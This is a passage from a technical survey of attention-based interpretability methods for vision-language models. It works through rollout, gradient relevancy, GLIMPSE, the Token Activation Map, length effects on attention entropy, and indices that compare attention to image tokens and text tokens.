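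In Qwen2.5-VL, each image token covers 28 by 28 pixels of the resized image, and a token's position depends on the width of the grid. If each row has $w$ tokens and counting starts from zero, token $k$ is in row $r = \lfloor k/w \rfloor$ and column $c = k \bmod w$, and its top left corner is at pixel $(28c, 28r)$. An image resized to 1,120 by 672 pixels has 40 by 24 tokens, so token 500 is in row 12, column 20, and starts at pixel (560, 336). The analyst then scales these coordinates back to the original photograph. A wrong value of $w$ puts the highlights in the wrong places, but the map still looks plausible.

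In tiled models, tokens from a tile and from the overview can cover the same pixel. Suppose MiniCPM-V-4.6 cuts an image into three by three slices with 64 tokens each and adds an overview with another 64. Each overview token then covers nine times the area of a slice token. One way to combine them is to spread each token's weight $a_j$ evenly over the set of pixels $B_j$ that it covers:

$$M(p) = \sum_{j:\, p \in B_j} \frac{a_j}{|B_j|}$$

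The values of $M$ over all pixels then sum to the total attention on the image. Assigning the full weight to every covered pixel instead would exaggerate the overview ninefold. Showing the overview and the slices as separate maps avoids having to choose between these methods.

Some image tokens do not correspond to particular regions of the image. InstructBLIP passes its language model 32 vectors that each draw on the whole image, much like the condensed vectors in Flamingo. To map attention back onto the image, an analyst can multiply the attention to each vector by that vector's attention to the patches and add up the products, but this assumes that attention in the condensing module shows what the vector contains. Xing and colleagues consider the alignment between features and image regions unreliable in models with several encoders or resolutions, and they optimise a mask over the pixels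 instead. *AnswerMap* also works in pixels, showing the model one horizontal or vertical strip of the image at a time and having it answer whether the queried object is in that strip.

Assigning each score to its patch also ignores how the vision encoder mixes information between patches. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues address this by propagating their scores back through both the language model and the encoder, although their case study of LLaVA stops at the language model's input.

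### Attention rollout

Reading one layer ignores the mixing that happened in the layers below it. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace attention back to the input. They average the heads of each layer into one matrix $W$ and then mix it with the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection that carries each token's own vector forward:

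$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,W^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

Multiplying the matrices adds up the contributions of every path from a token in the last layer to a token in the input, where a path's contribution is the product of the weights along it.

A model with two image tokens, $v_1$ and $v_2$, followed by a question token $q$ shows how this works. In layer 1, $v_1$ can attend only to itself, $v_2$ has weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and $q$ has weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). In layer 2, $q$ has weights (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). After mixing with the identity matrix, the first layer and the row of $q$ in the second are

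$$\hat{A}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(2)}_q = (0.05,\ 0.15,\ 0.8).$$

Their product is (0.1675, 0.3525, 0.48). The score of $v_1$ is the sum of 0.05 from direct attention in layer 2, 0.0375 through $v_2$, and 0.08 through what $q$ had already received from $v_1$ in layer 1. Raw attention in layer 2 gives $v_2$ three times the weight of $v_1$, but rollout reduces this ratio to about 2.1, mainly because part of what $q$ receives from $v_2$ came from $v_1$.

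The equal split between attention and residual is an assumption that affects the result. With a residual weight of 0.9, the ratio in the example would be 2.8. In a real layer, the split depends on the lengths of the vectors involved and differs between tokens. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward parts. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only for propagation under the rollout approximation, not for the exact evolution of the model's hidden states, and a rollout map cannot support a much stronger claim.

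Rollout takes little compute. It needs one forward pass, and a single row takes about $L n^2$ multiplications, or 15 million for a LLaVA prompt with 693 tokens and 32 layers. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as capacities of pipes and calculates the largest flow from a position to each input token. They report that its computation grows with $L^2 n^4$, which is over $10^{14}$ steps for the same prompt.

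The original experiments used text encoders without a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in a causal model both methods will favour early tokens, and they recommend correcting for the number of tokens that each position can attend to before applying rollout. In the three-token example, if every token spread its attention evenly over the tokens visible to it, 32 layers of uncorrected rollout would give $v_1$ more than 99.9% of the total for $q$, because attention can move toward the start of the sequence but never back.

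The artifacts can also appear elsewhere. *AtMan* (2023) applied rollout to a generative model of images and text and found large spurious peaks on the last two image patches, possibly because of the causal mask. Although the mask by itself would favour the first patches, only the last patches can attend to nearly the whole image, so the model may have learned to collect information there.

Rollout is further limited because it does not depend on the word being explained, so the map for a given position is the same for "red" as for "blue". It also needs an attention matrix from every layer, which hybrid models such as MiniCPM-V-4.6 cannot supply.

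### Weighting by the value vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, include the value vectors that rollout leaves out. A head adds $a_{ij} v_j$ to its output, and the layer then multiplies this by the head's part $W^O$ of the output matrix. They measure the length of the result:

$$\lVert a_{ij}\, v_j W^O \rVert = a_{ij}\, \lVert v_j W^O \rVert$$

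In layer 2 of the example, $q$ has a weight of 0.1 on $v_1$ and 0.3 on $v_2$. If the value vector of $v_2$ is a tenth as long as that of $v_1$ after this multiplication, the contributions are 0.1 and 0.03, so $v_1$ contributes more than three times as much as $v_2$ even though $v_2$ has the larger attention weight.

Kobayashi and colleagues found that vector lengths in one head of BERT ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. For separator tokens, which mark the end of a passage and are common among attention sinks, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so high weights tended to go with short vectors and the two partly cancelled out. More common words also had shorter vectors, but their attention weights showed almost no relation to frequency.

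The method requires one forward pass and some extra matrix multiplications. It assumes that a longer vector contributes more, which ignores direction. Two long vectors pointing in opposite directions can cancel, and a vector can be long in a direction that no later layer uses. The method also covers only one layer at a time and does not trace where the contents of each vector came from.

### Gradient-weighted relevancy

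Chefer and colleagues weight attention by its effect on a chosen output. For a VLM, this can be the logit $y$ of the word "red", which is the model's score for that word before the final softmax. One backward pass gives the gradient of $y$ with respect to every attention weight. Each layer then contributes

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_h} \odot A_h\right), \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A} R,$$

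where $H$ is the number of heads, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $R$ starts as the identity matrix. The analyst applies the update from the first layer to the last and reads the row of the position that predicted the word. Heads that did not matter for "red" have small gradients and so little influence on the average.

This method also accounts for the value vectors. Since the head's output is $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$,

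$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_{ij}} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j .$$

The gradient is therefore large only if the value vector is long enough and points in a direction that raises the score of "red". Relevancy uses the part of the vector that affects this output, while norm weighting uses only the vector's length.

The update is the same as multiplying $R$ by $I + \bar{A}$, so relevancy is a form of rollout with gradient-weighted matrices and no rescaling. If the example has one head per layer and every gradient is 1, the row of $q$ is (0.67, 1.41, 1.92), exactly four times the rollout scores. If the gradient for $v_2$ in layer 2 is instead −1, because attending to $v_2$ there lowered the answer's score, the method sets that entry to zero, and the scores of $v_1$ and $v_2$ become 0.52 and 0.96. Subtracting the entry would have given 0.37 and 0.51. The map leaves out evidence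 against the answer, and it may still highlight the token that provided this evidence if that token helped in another layer.

This one update is enough for a model like LLaVA, which puts image and text in one sequence. For models with cross-attention, Chefer and colleagues keep separate relevancy matrices for image-to-image, text-to-text and mixed pairs, and use a different update for the cross-attention layers. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues adapted the method to LLaVA. Xing and colleagues found that the method does not apply to Cambrian, a VLM that combines four vision encoders, some of which are not transformers.

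The method requires one forward pass plus one backward pass for every word the analyst wants to explain. Memory is often the harder limit, because the gradients take up as much space as the attention matrices. With 4,000 tokens, LLaVA's attention matrices alone would hold about 16 billion numbers. A gradient also describes only the effect of a small change, so when the model gives its answer a probability near 1, the gradient can be close to zero even for a region that mattered.

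Chefer and colleagues tested the method on much smaller models than today's VLMs. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, Shen found that propagating relevancy through every layer gave poor maps and that using only the last 12 layers worked much better. Shen attributes this to noise that accumulates from the early layers. Relevancy can also highlight empty regions. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration* (2025) rejects raw weights from single layers as unreliable and uses relevancy scores instead, but on a plain black image, less than 10% of the image tokens received over half of the total relevancy. A simple way to find such patterns is to compute the map for a blank image too.

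### GLIMPSE

Shen's GLIMPSE produces one map for a whole generated answer by extending gradient-weighted relevancy with weights for heads, layers and words. Within each layer, it averages each head's attention over the positions with positive gradients and converts these averages into head weights with a softmax at a temperature of 0.5. The averages lie between 0 and 1, so one head's weight can be at most about 7.4 times another's, and the result usually stays fairly close to a plain average over heads.

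The layer weights matter far more. With $g_\ell$ as the total size of the gradients in layer $\ell$, the weight is

$$\alpha_\ell = \frac{g_\ell\, e^{\lambda_d \ell}}{\sum_k g_k\, e^{\lambda_d k}}, \qquad \lambda_d = 0.2 .$$

GLIMPSE uses all the layers, but its exponential term gives the early ones so little weight that the effect is almost the same as excluding them. If the gradients were equally large everywhere, the deepest 12 layers would receive about 91% of the total weight.

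For each generated token, GLIMPSE then builds the matrix $I + \alpha_\ell E_\ell$ for each layer, where $E_\ell$ is the layer's weighted attention, and uses it to update $R$. The printed update is $R \leftarrow R + (I + \alpha_\ell E_\ell)R$, which counts $R$ twice and halves the effect of attention relative to the residual. Shen cites Chefer and colleagues for this step, but their rule counts $R$ once, so it would be worth checking the code before reproducing the method. The gradient of a word's logit is also zero in the rows for the word's own position and all later ones, so the choice of row needs care.

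The final map is a weighted average of the maps for the individual tokens. Each token's weight is proportional to its probability $p_t$ multiplied by its average relevancy to the prompt tokens. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL described several dishes of food and wrongly included noodles. It assigned that word a low probability, so the word had little influence on the map. The weighting makes the map cleaner but less useful for finding mistakes, since it hides low-probability errors and keeps high-probability ones. An analyst who suspects a particular word can look at the map for that word alone.

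GLIMPSE needs one backward pass per generated token. Its main assumption is that deeper layers matter more. Without the exponential term in the depth weighting, the maps agreed with human attention less than chance would predict. But Shen compared settings using only this agreement, on one model, so the depth weighting may make the maps more plausible without making them more faithful. Shen also suggests an optional instruction that tells the model to locate the important regions before answering, because this can give more concentrated maps. However, changing the prompt means running the model again, and the new map may not explain the original answer.

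### Token Activation Map

The Token Activation Map (TAM), which Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, introduced, uses neither attention weights nor gradients. It takes the final vector $F_j$ at each image token and multiplies it by the vector $w_t$ that the output layer uses to score the word $t$:

$$A_t(j) = \max(0,\ F_j \cdot w_t)$$

A high value means that the final vector at that image position would itself give the word a high score. Maps like this often contain traces of other words. In one of their examples, the map for "fork" also lit up the plate, which the caption had mentioned earlier. Li and colleagues therefore average the maps of the earlier prompt and answer tokens, weighted by how strongly each is related to the current word, and subtract this average $E$ after scaling it by a factor $s$:

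$$A'_t = A_t - sE, \qquad s = \frac{A_t \cdot E}{E \cdot E}$$

This $s$ minimizes the sum of squares of the remainder. Suppose the map for "fork" is 3 on the plate and 4 on the fork, and the map for "plate" is 6 and 1. With "plate" as the only earlier word, $s$ is 22/37, or about 0.59. Subtracting $s$ times the "plate" map from the "fork" map leaves −0.57 on the plate, which the method sets to zero, and 3.41 on the fork. A filter then removes isolated specks by sorting the nine values in each 3 by 3 window and giving the most weight to those near the median.

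TAM needs only one forward pass and works with fast attention software that never stores the weights. However, *AnswerMap* notes that TAM cannot explain answers that are not words, such as coordinates. TAM can also separate related objects too strictly. If the plate helped the model recognise the fork, the subtraction could remove that evidence.

A more basic limitation is that the final vectors at the image positions, $F_j$, do not feed into the answer. The last layer's attention reads the vectors that enter that layer, and only the final vector at the predicting position determines the next word. When the image comes before the question, $F_j$ does not depend on the question, so the map of "red" before subtraction is the same for every question about the photograph. Li and colleagues call their subtraction "estimated causal inference", but it involves no intervention on the model. They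 judge the maps by their overlap with labelled objects, which they describe as a measure of plausibility rather than faithfulness. TAM is therefore better suited to showing where the model represents a fork, for example, than to showing which part of the image led it to write "fork".

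## How input length changes attention statistics

Attention weights are harder to compare between prompts of different lengths, such as a question on its own and the same question with a photograph, than within one prompt, as in a heat map. Each row of weights must sum to 1, so adding the photograph's tokens reduces the weights on the text even if the model gives every word the same score as before.

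### One token among many

If a query spreads its attention evenly over $n$ visible tokens, each one gets $1/n$, the uniform share. Now suppose that one token, perhaps the word "bus", scores $d$ higher than the other $n-1$ tokens, which all have the same score. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the common score can be 0, and the weight on "bus" is

$$a = \frac{e^d}{e^d + n - 1}.$$

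With 64 text tokens and $d = 5$, this is 148.4/(148.4 + 63), or 70%. Adding 576 image tokens with the same score as the ordinary words raises $n$ to 640, and the weight falls to 148.4/(148.4 + 639), or 19%. Solving the formula for $d$ gives the gap that a given weight requires:

$$d = \log\frac{a}{1-a} + \log(n-1)$$

To keep 70% of its attention on "bus" in the longer prompt, the head would need a gap of about 7.3.

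Attention entropy, which measures how widely a query spreads its attention, is

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j \log a_j .$$

The entropy of attention weights over $n$ tokens reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when every weight equals $1/n$. With natural logarithms, this maximum rises from 4.16 nats for 64 tokens to 6.46 for 640.

Models differ in how much a photograph dilutes the attention. *MINT* reports 32 image tokens for MiniGPT-4, 256 for Qwen-VL and 576 for LLaVA-1.5. The table shows the same hypothetical head, with $d = 5$ and 64 text tokens, for each of these image token counts.

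| Image tokens | $n$ | Uniform share | Weight on "bus" | Multiple of uniform share | Entropy | Ceiling | Entropy / ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 1.56% | 70% | 45 | 1.84 | 4.16 | 0.44 |
| 32 | 96 | 1.04% | 61% | 59 | 2.45 | 4.56 | 0.54 |
| 256 | 320 | 0.31% | 32% | 102 | 4.56 | 5.77 | 0.79 |
| 576 | 640 | 0.16% | 19% | 121 | 5.73 | 6.46 | 0.89 |

Real image tokens don't all score the same as ordinary words. If each of the 576 scored 3 lower, "bus" would keep 62% of the attention, and if each scored 2 higher, "bus" would keep only 3%. Some loss is unavoidable because every added token strictly lowers all the existing softmax weights, as *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) points out.

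If the scores stay the same, the extra tokens multiply all the text weights by the same factor, 0.27 in the example with 576 image tokens. The ratios between words do not change, and rescaling the text weights to sum to 1 restores the original 70%. An analyst can therefore separate dilution from other effects by rescaling the text weights from the run with the photograph and comparing them with the text-only run. Any remaining difference comes from changed scores, which arise because the photograph also shifts the positions of later words and, after the first layer, changes their vectors. For long generated texts, *SharpDraft* (2026) similarly separates the number of keys from the score contrast between the top keys and the rest.

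The right value of $n$ is the number of tokens the query can attend to in that layer, which can be smaller than the prompt length. Text before the photograph cannot attend to it, so adding the photograph does not change that text's attention rows. In Gemma 4's local layers, $n$ stops growing at 512 or 1,024 tokens, while it keeps growing in the global layers.

### What each correction leaves uncorrected

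Multiplying a weight by $n$ expresses it as a multiple of the uniform share. In the table, this multiple rises from 45 to 121 while the weight falls from 70% to 19%. The multiple can never exceed $n$, so a head that kept 70% of its attention on one token would have a multiple of 45 in the short prompt and 448 in the long one. The correction works well for small weights but exaggerates the effect of length for dominant ones. The formula for $d$ above avoids this and gives 5 for every row of the table. For a real head, $d$ is the difference between a token's score and a kind of average of the other scores (the logarithm of their mean exponential), so it still depends on the other tokens in the prompt.

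Dividing entropy by $\log n$ gives normalised entropy, which always lies between 0 and 1 but still depends on length. If the score gap stays at 5 as the input gets longer, normalised entropy doubles from 0.44 to 0.89. If the head instead keeps 70% of its attention on "bus", it falls from 0.44 to 0.39. Before interpreting a difference, an analyst therefore has to decide whether unchanged behaviour means the same scores or the same weights.

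The drift is smaller for heads that spread their attention widely. *Neural Dimensional Analysis* (2026) derives an approximation for scores with a small variance $v$:

$$H \approx \log n - \frac{v}{2}$$

With $v = 0.5$, normalised entropy rises only from 0.94 to 0.96 as the input gets longer. The gap between the entropy and its maximum stays at 0.25, so the gap is the better measure for such heads. For the head that singles out "bus", however, the gap shrinks from 2.32 to 0.74, because one high score affects the variance less when there are more tokens.

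Another approach computes entropy over a fixed number of tokens. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) defines two such measures alongside normalised entropy. One rescales the $k$ largest weights to sum to 1 and computes their entropy, and the other does the same for the first 256 visible positions. *DashAttention* (2026) notes that the entropy of $k$ weights cannot exceed $\log k$ at any prompt length. With $k = 16$, the rescaled weight on "bus" is 91% in both the short and the long prompt. But the rescaling hides the fact that the top 16 tokens hold 77% of all the attention in the short prompt and only 21% in the long one. With real scores, the top 16 of 640 tokens are also a much more select group than the top 16 of 64, which makes the two prompts harder to compare. The first 256 positions are a poor choice for LLaVA because they contain the introductory text and the upper part of the photograph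 but not the question.

Some published measures overcorrect for length. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) averages the attention matrices over heads and samples, sums $-\bar{a}_{ij}\log \bar{a}_{ij}$ over the whole matrix, and divides by $N^2$, where $N$ is the number of tokens. The matrix has only $N$ rows, so this divides by $N$ once too often. In a causal model with even attention, the result would be 0.050 for 64 tokens and 0.0085 for 640, so attention would appear far more concentrated in the longer prompt even though it was as spread out as possible in both. Averaging over heads before taking the entropy also hides the difference between one broad head and several narrow ones. If two heads each attend to a single, different token, both have an entropy of 0, but their average has an entropy of $\log 2$.

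### Softmax dispersion

The tendency of attention to flatten as the input grows is called softmax dispersion. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that it is inevitable when scores stay within fixed limits. If every score lies between $m$ and $M$, then

$$\frac{e^{-(M-m)}}{n} \le a_j \le \frac{e^{M-m}}{n},$$

so each weight shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism*, extend this to any similar normalisation that does not take the number of tokens into account. Vasylenko and colleagues define complete dispersion as normalised entropy approaching 1 with growing $n$, and softmax with bounded scores meets this definition. The standard correction for length therefore has a length trend of its own.

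These results describe very long inputs, and the limits may not matter at the length of a LLaVA prompt. If a head's scores differ by at most 5, no weight can exceed $148/n$, or 23% at 640 tokens. If they can differ by up to 10, the limit is $22{,}026/n$, which is above 1 at 640 tokens and so doesn't constrain the weights. A single token that scores 10 higher than all the others would get 97% of the attention. Whether a photograph disperses a head's attention therefore depends on the head's score gaps, which an analyst can measure from the queries and keys.

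Experiments show dispersion in trained models too. In *Softmax is not Enough*, a model trained on sets of up to 16 items spread its attention toward uniform when given larger sets. Mudarisov and colleagues studied the 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 on chapters of *War and Peace*. For each head, they selected the tokens with the largest weights, added up their weighted vectors and measured the distance from this sum to the remaining tokens. When they selected more than about 6% of the tokens (some 60 out of 1,024), they could not statistically distinguish these distances from those their formula predicts for a random selection. This test concerns the geometry of the vectors, and finding no difference does not establish that the weights were uniform. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes poor retrieval from very large document collections to dispersion.

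One remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with length. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* tests SSMax, which uses the factor $s \log n$, where $s$ is a tuned constant and $n$ is the number of tokens. A token that scores $d$ above each of the others then gets $n^{sd}$ times the weight of each, instead of $e^d$ times. When $sd > 1$, this ratio grows faster than the number of other tokens, $n-1$.

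The factor $\log n$ suits the "bus" example, where all the other tokens have equal scores, but not every head. According to *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026), the right factor depends on how many tokens score close to the top one, and earlier proposals range from $(\log n)^{1/2}$ to $(\log n)^2$. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025), for instance, arrives at $\sqrt{\log n}$ for normally distributed scores. Vasylenko and colleagues let each head of a 120-million-parameter language model learn its own scaling. The learned scalings differed widely between heads, and a simple $\log n$ curve fitted many of them poorly. A single formula is therefore unlikely to remove the effect of length from all 1,024 heads of LLaVA.

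### The length of the training texts

A trained model's attention disperses as its input grows, but training on longer inputs can have the opposite effect, because the model can learn larger score gaps. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on sequences of 256 to 8,192 tokens, using the same total computation for each. On held-out text of equal length, the models trained on longer sequences had lower attention entropy at every length tested. Two models can therefore differ in entropy on the same prompt because of how they were trained, even if they use the prompt in the same way.

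Muhtar and colleagues gave the models trained on shorter sequences more training steps to keep the computation equal, so the models differed in both sequence length and number of steps. Some models also had to process texts far longer than any in their training. But the pattern still held at 512 tokens, where only the model trained on 256 tokens received texts longer than its training sequences.

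Sparsity can be measured as the fraction of attention weights below a fixed threshold, such as 0.001. This works for comparing models at the same input length, but not for comparing results across lengths. An even spread over 8,192 tokens gives each a weight of about 0.00012, so all the weights would count as near zero. An even spread over 512 tokens gives each about 0.002, so none of the weights on visible tokens would. Part of any increase in this measure with prompt length therefore comes from spreading the same total attention over more tokens.

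Attention can change abruptly once a prompt exceeds the training length. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) compared two 1.1-billion-parameter language models trained on 2,048 tokens, one with rotary position encoding and one with no position encoding. In both, average attention entropy began to climb steeply at about the length where perplexity, a measure of prediction error, began to rise. This happened about 10% beyond the training length with rotary encoding and about 20% beyond it with no position encoding.

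Multiplying all the scores by 1.2 let the model without position encoding handle 4,096 tokens. On a test set of books, its perplexity at that length fell from 327 to 16, close to the 14.6 it achieved at 2,048. Wang and colleagues recommend factors of about 1.5 and 1.8 for four and eight times the training length, but these worked much less well on the same books, giving perplexities of 45 and 199. None of the factors they tried on the rotary model, from 0.8 to 1.4, helped. Its entropy must therefore have risen for some reason besides the extra tokens in the denominator, probably because unfamiliar positions changed the scores.

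A separate factor for each head worked better than a single shared factor. Within a layer, heads with concentrated attention needed larger factors than heads with broad attention. This fits the formula for $d$, since only a head that concentrates on a few tokens needs wider gaps to keep the same weights.

### Different weights with the same output

Length also affects whether a head's output determines its weights. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) calls attention weights identifiable if only one set of weights could have produced the output. Suppose a head has one-dimensional value vectors, and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights are then not identifiable, because (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 2. Moving weight from the middle token equally to the two outer ones never changes the output.

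The earlier count of equations and unknowns applies to any head. When the number of tokens $n$ is larger than the head dimension $d_h$, at least $n - d_h$ independent changes to the attention weights leave the output unchanged, or one fewer if the weights must still sum to 1. With 64 text tokens and LLaVA's head dimension of 128, only one set of weights produces a given output, as long as the value vectors are linearly independent. Adding 576 image tokens brings $n$ to 640, which allows at least 512 independent changes, or 511 that preserve the sum.

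The new weights must also be non-negative. Softmax never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero, so the weights can always move a small distance in any of these directions. But they must stop when the first one reaches zero, and that distance may be very short because most weights are tiny with 640 tokens. So the proof shows that alternative weights exist, but not that they would look different on a heat map.

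Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, whose heads have dimension 64, effective and raw attention were identical for texts of up to 64 tokens, but their correlation fell as texts grew from there to 128 tokens. Effective attention can also be hard to interpret. In the three-token example, both sets of weights have the effective attention (0.14, 0.29, 0.43), which does not sum to 1 and ranks the third token highest only because its value is largest. Effective weights can also be negative.

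Naim and Asher's efficient attention adds the condition that the weights sum to 1. It appears able to produce negative weights, although they claim it never does. With the same three values and the softmax weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), their projection gives about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15).

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) reply in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that Brunner and colleagues considered only the values and ignored how queries and keys produce the weights. The matrix of scores is a product of queries and keys, so its rank, the number of independent rows, cannot exceed the key dimension. An arbitrary alternative attention matrix for 640 tokens may need scores of rank 639, but a LLaVA head can only produce scores of rank 128 or less.

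Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, using a model with keys of dimension 64. For each review, they constructed 1,000 alternative attention matrices that met all of Brunner and colleagues' conditions. Every alternative required scores of a higher rank than the head could produce. But they generated the alternatives at random, and random matrices almost always have full rank, so the test does not rule out an alternative that the head could produce. They conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof suggests but can still fail to be unique.

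The reply is also valid for a single row with the keys and values fixed. To reproduce the output, the 128 numbers in the query must satisfy 128 conditions. Such a system normally has isolated solutions rather than a continuous range of them, so small changes to the query would alter the output.

### Position effects

Where a token stands in the sequence affects its attention as well. The causal mask's bias toward early tokens in column totals is easy to calculate. If every query spread its attention evenly over the tokens it can attend to, token $j$ would receive a total of

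$$c_j = \sum_{i=j}^{n} \frac{1}{i}.$$

In a causal model, if each of $n$ tokens spread its attention uniformly over the tokens visible to it, the column total for token $j$ would be $c_j = \sum_{i=j}^{n} 1/i$. With 640 tokens, $c_j$ is 7.04 for the first token, 0.70 for the 320th and 0.0016 for the last. A column total should therefore be compared with $c_j$ instead of the average column total. Reading a single row avoids the problem, because all its visible tokens have the same uniform share.

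Position encodings can also reduce attention to distant tokens. ALiBi, a method that Vasylenko and colleagues discuss, subtracts a penalty from each score proportional to the distance between the two tokens. With a slope of 0.01 per token, inserting 576 image tokens between an instruction and a question lowers the instruction's score by 5.76, which more than cancels the gap of 5 in the "bus" example. Rotary encoding, which LLaVA uses, has no fixed penalty, but Muhtar and colleagues describe a similar decline in attention with distance. Inserting an image can therefore reduce attention to earlier text through distance as well as dilution. Replacing the photograph with a blank image of the same size keeps both constant.

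Small attention weights can hide position effects. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) shows that when a token's position shifts, its attention weight changes in proportion to the weight itself. If the same shift lowers two scores by 0.1, a weight of 0.2 falls by nearly 0.02, but a weight of 0.002 falls by only 0.0002. Both weights fall by about 10%, but the absolute differences would suggest that position hardly matters for image tokens with small weights. Comparing the logarithms of the weights avoids this problem.

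Position can also create bright areas on a map that are unrelated to the picture's content. In heat maps of LLaVA-1.5-7B, *MINT* found individual heads with strong attention to the end of the image sequence, even where those tokens were padding. Some versions of LLaVA pad a photograph to a square before encoding it. A 4:3 photograph then fills only 18 of the 24 rows, and if the padding is split evenly, the last 72 image tokens cover a blank strip at the bottom. These tokens might receive strong attention because they are the closest to the question or because, like the last patches in *AtMan*, they can attend to nearly the whole image.

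Moving the padding to the top of the image tests whether a head responds to the blank strip or to its position. If the head responds to the strip, the bright area moves with it, and if it responds to the position, the bright area stays at the bottom. Averaging maps over many unrelated photographs also shows which positions a head favours regardless of content, although photographers tend to place their subjects near the centre, so some of that pattern may reflect content.

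## Comparing attention to image tokens and text tokens

Many papers report that vision-language models favour text over images, usually with attention weights as part of the evidence. But the same weights can support opposite conclusions, depending on whether attention is totalled or averaged per token. Wu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMMU-Pro and measured how the answer tokens attended to the prompt. In the last two layers, image tokens received 54.4% of this attention, which could be reported as the model attending mostly to the image. The average text token, however, received about 33 times as much attention as the average image token, and the paper concludes that text dominates. Image tokens could still receive more attention in total because, by the paper's count, the prompts had about thirty of them for every text token.

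### Three indices from one set of weights

Let $A_T$ and $A_I$ be the attention shares of the prompt's text and image tokens, rescaled so that they sum to 1. Let $n_T$ and $n_I$ be the numbers of tokens, and $n$ their sum. The Modality Dominance Index (MDI) of Wu and colleagues is the ratio of per-token attention:

$$\text{MDI} = \frac{A_T / n_T}{A_I / n_I}$$

An MDI of 1 means that text and image tokens receive the same attention on average, and a higher value favours text. Their Attention Efficiency Index (AEI) divides the attention share of text by its share of the tokens:

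$$\text{AEI} = \frac{A_T}{n_T / n}$$

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, use relative attention per token (RAPT), which divides the per-token attention of a group $S$ by the average over the whole input:

$$\text{RAPT}_S = \frac{A_S / n_S}{1/n}$$

RAPT is a group's average attention per token divided by what each token would receive if attention were spread evenly. For text, RAPT equals the AEI, and the MDI is the RAPT of text divided by the RAPT of the image. For a single prompt with known token counts, any one of these numbers determines the others, so reporting several adds no independent evidence.

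The appendix tables of Wu and colleagues give average totals and token counts for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from which all the indices follow.

| Statistic, last two layers | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention share of the image | as published | 54.4% |
| AEI, or RAPT of text | 0.456 / (118.6 / 3,702.6) | 14.2 |
| RAPT of the image | 0.544 / (3,584 / 3,702.6) | 0.56 |
| MDI | 14.2 / 0.56 | 25.3 |

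The AEI is highest when text gets all the attention, where it equals $n/n_T$. This maximum is about 31 for this row but 5.9 for LLaVA-1.5 with 576 image tokens and 117 text tokens. Even if LLaVA-1.5 gave the image no attention, its AEI would be less than half that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which gives the image more than half its attention. The AEI is therefore unsuitable for comparing models with different token counts.

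### Averages and token counts

The MDI in the table is 25.3, but the published value is 33.1, because the averaging was done in a different order. Suppose text receives half the attention in each of two questions, one with 40 text tokens and the other with 160. The attention per text token is 0.0125 for the short question and 0.0031 for the long one, which averages to 0.0078. Dividing the average share by the average number of tokens instead gives 0.5/100, or 0.005. With 1,000 image tokens per question, the first method gives an MDI of 15.6 and the second gives 10.

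Wu and colleagues calculate per-token attention for each question, average it over the questions, and then divide the text average by the image average. This gives short questions more influence. They calculate the AEI from average attention totals and average token counts, so the two indices in each row of their results weight the questions differently. Either method is defensible, but a published value is hard to reproduce unless the paper states which one it used.

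The number of image tokens matters more here. The published count of 3,584 is doubtful, as explained earlier. If the real count were 1,280, the limit for a single image, the MDI would fall from 33 to about 12. Two example questions in the same paper suggest an even lower count. In one, the image received 54% of the attention and the MDI was 2.3. In the other, text received 72% and the MDI was 7.1. For a single question, these two numbers give the ratio of image tokens to text tokens, which is about 2.7 in the first case and 2.8 in the second. If that ratio were typical, the MDI for the whole benchmark would be about 2.3. The two images may just have been small, but the figure of 33 needs checking against the processed prompts. The 54.4% figure does not depend on the token count.

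The result for LLaVA-1.5 is more reliable because the model always has 576 image tokens. Its published totals for the last two layers give an MDI of 12.4 (the paper lists 15.6), so text tokens received far more attention per token than image tokens.

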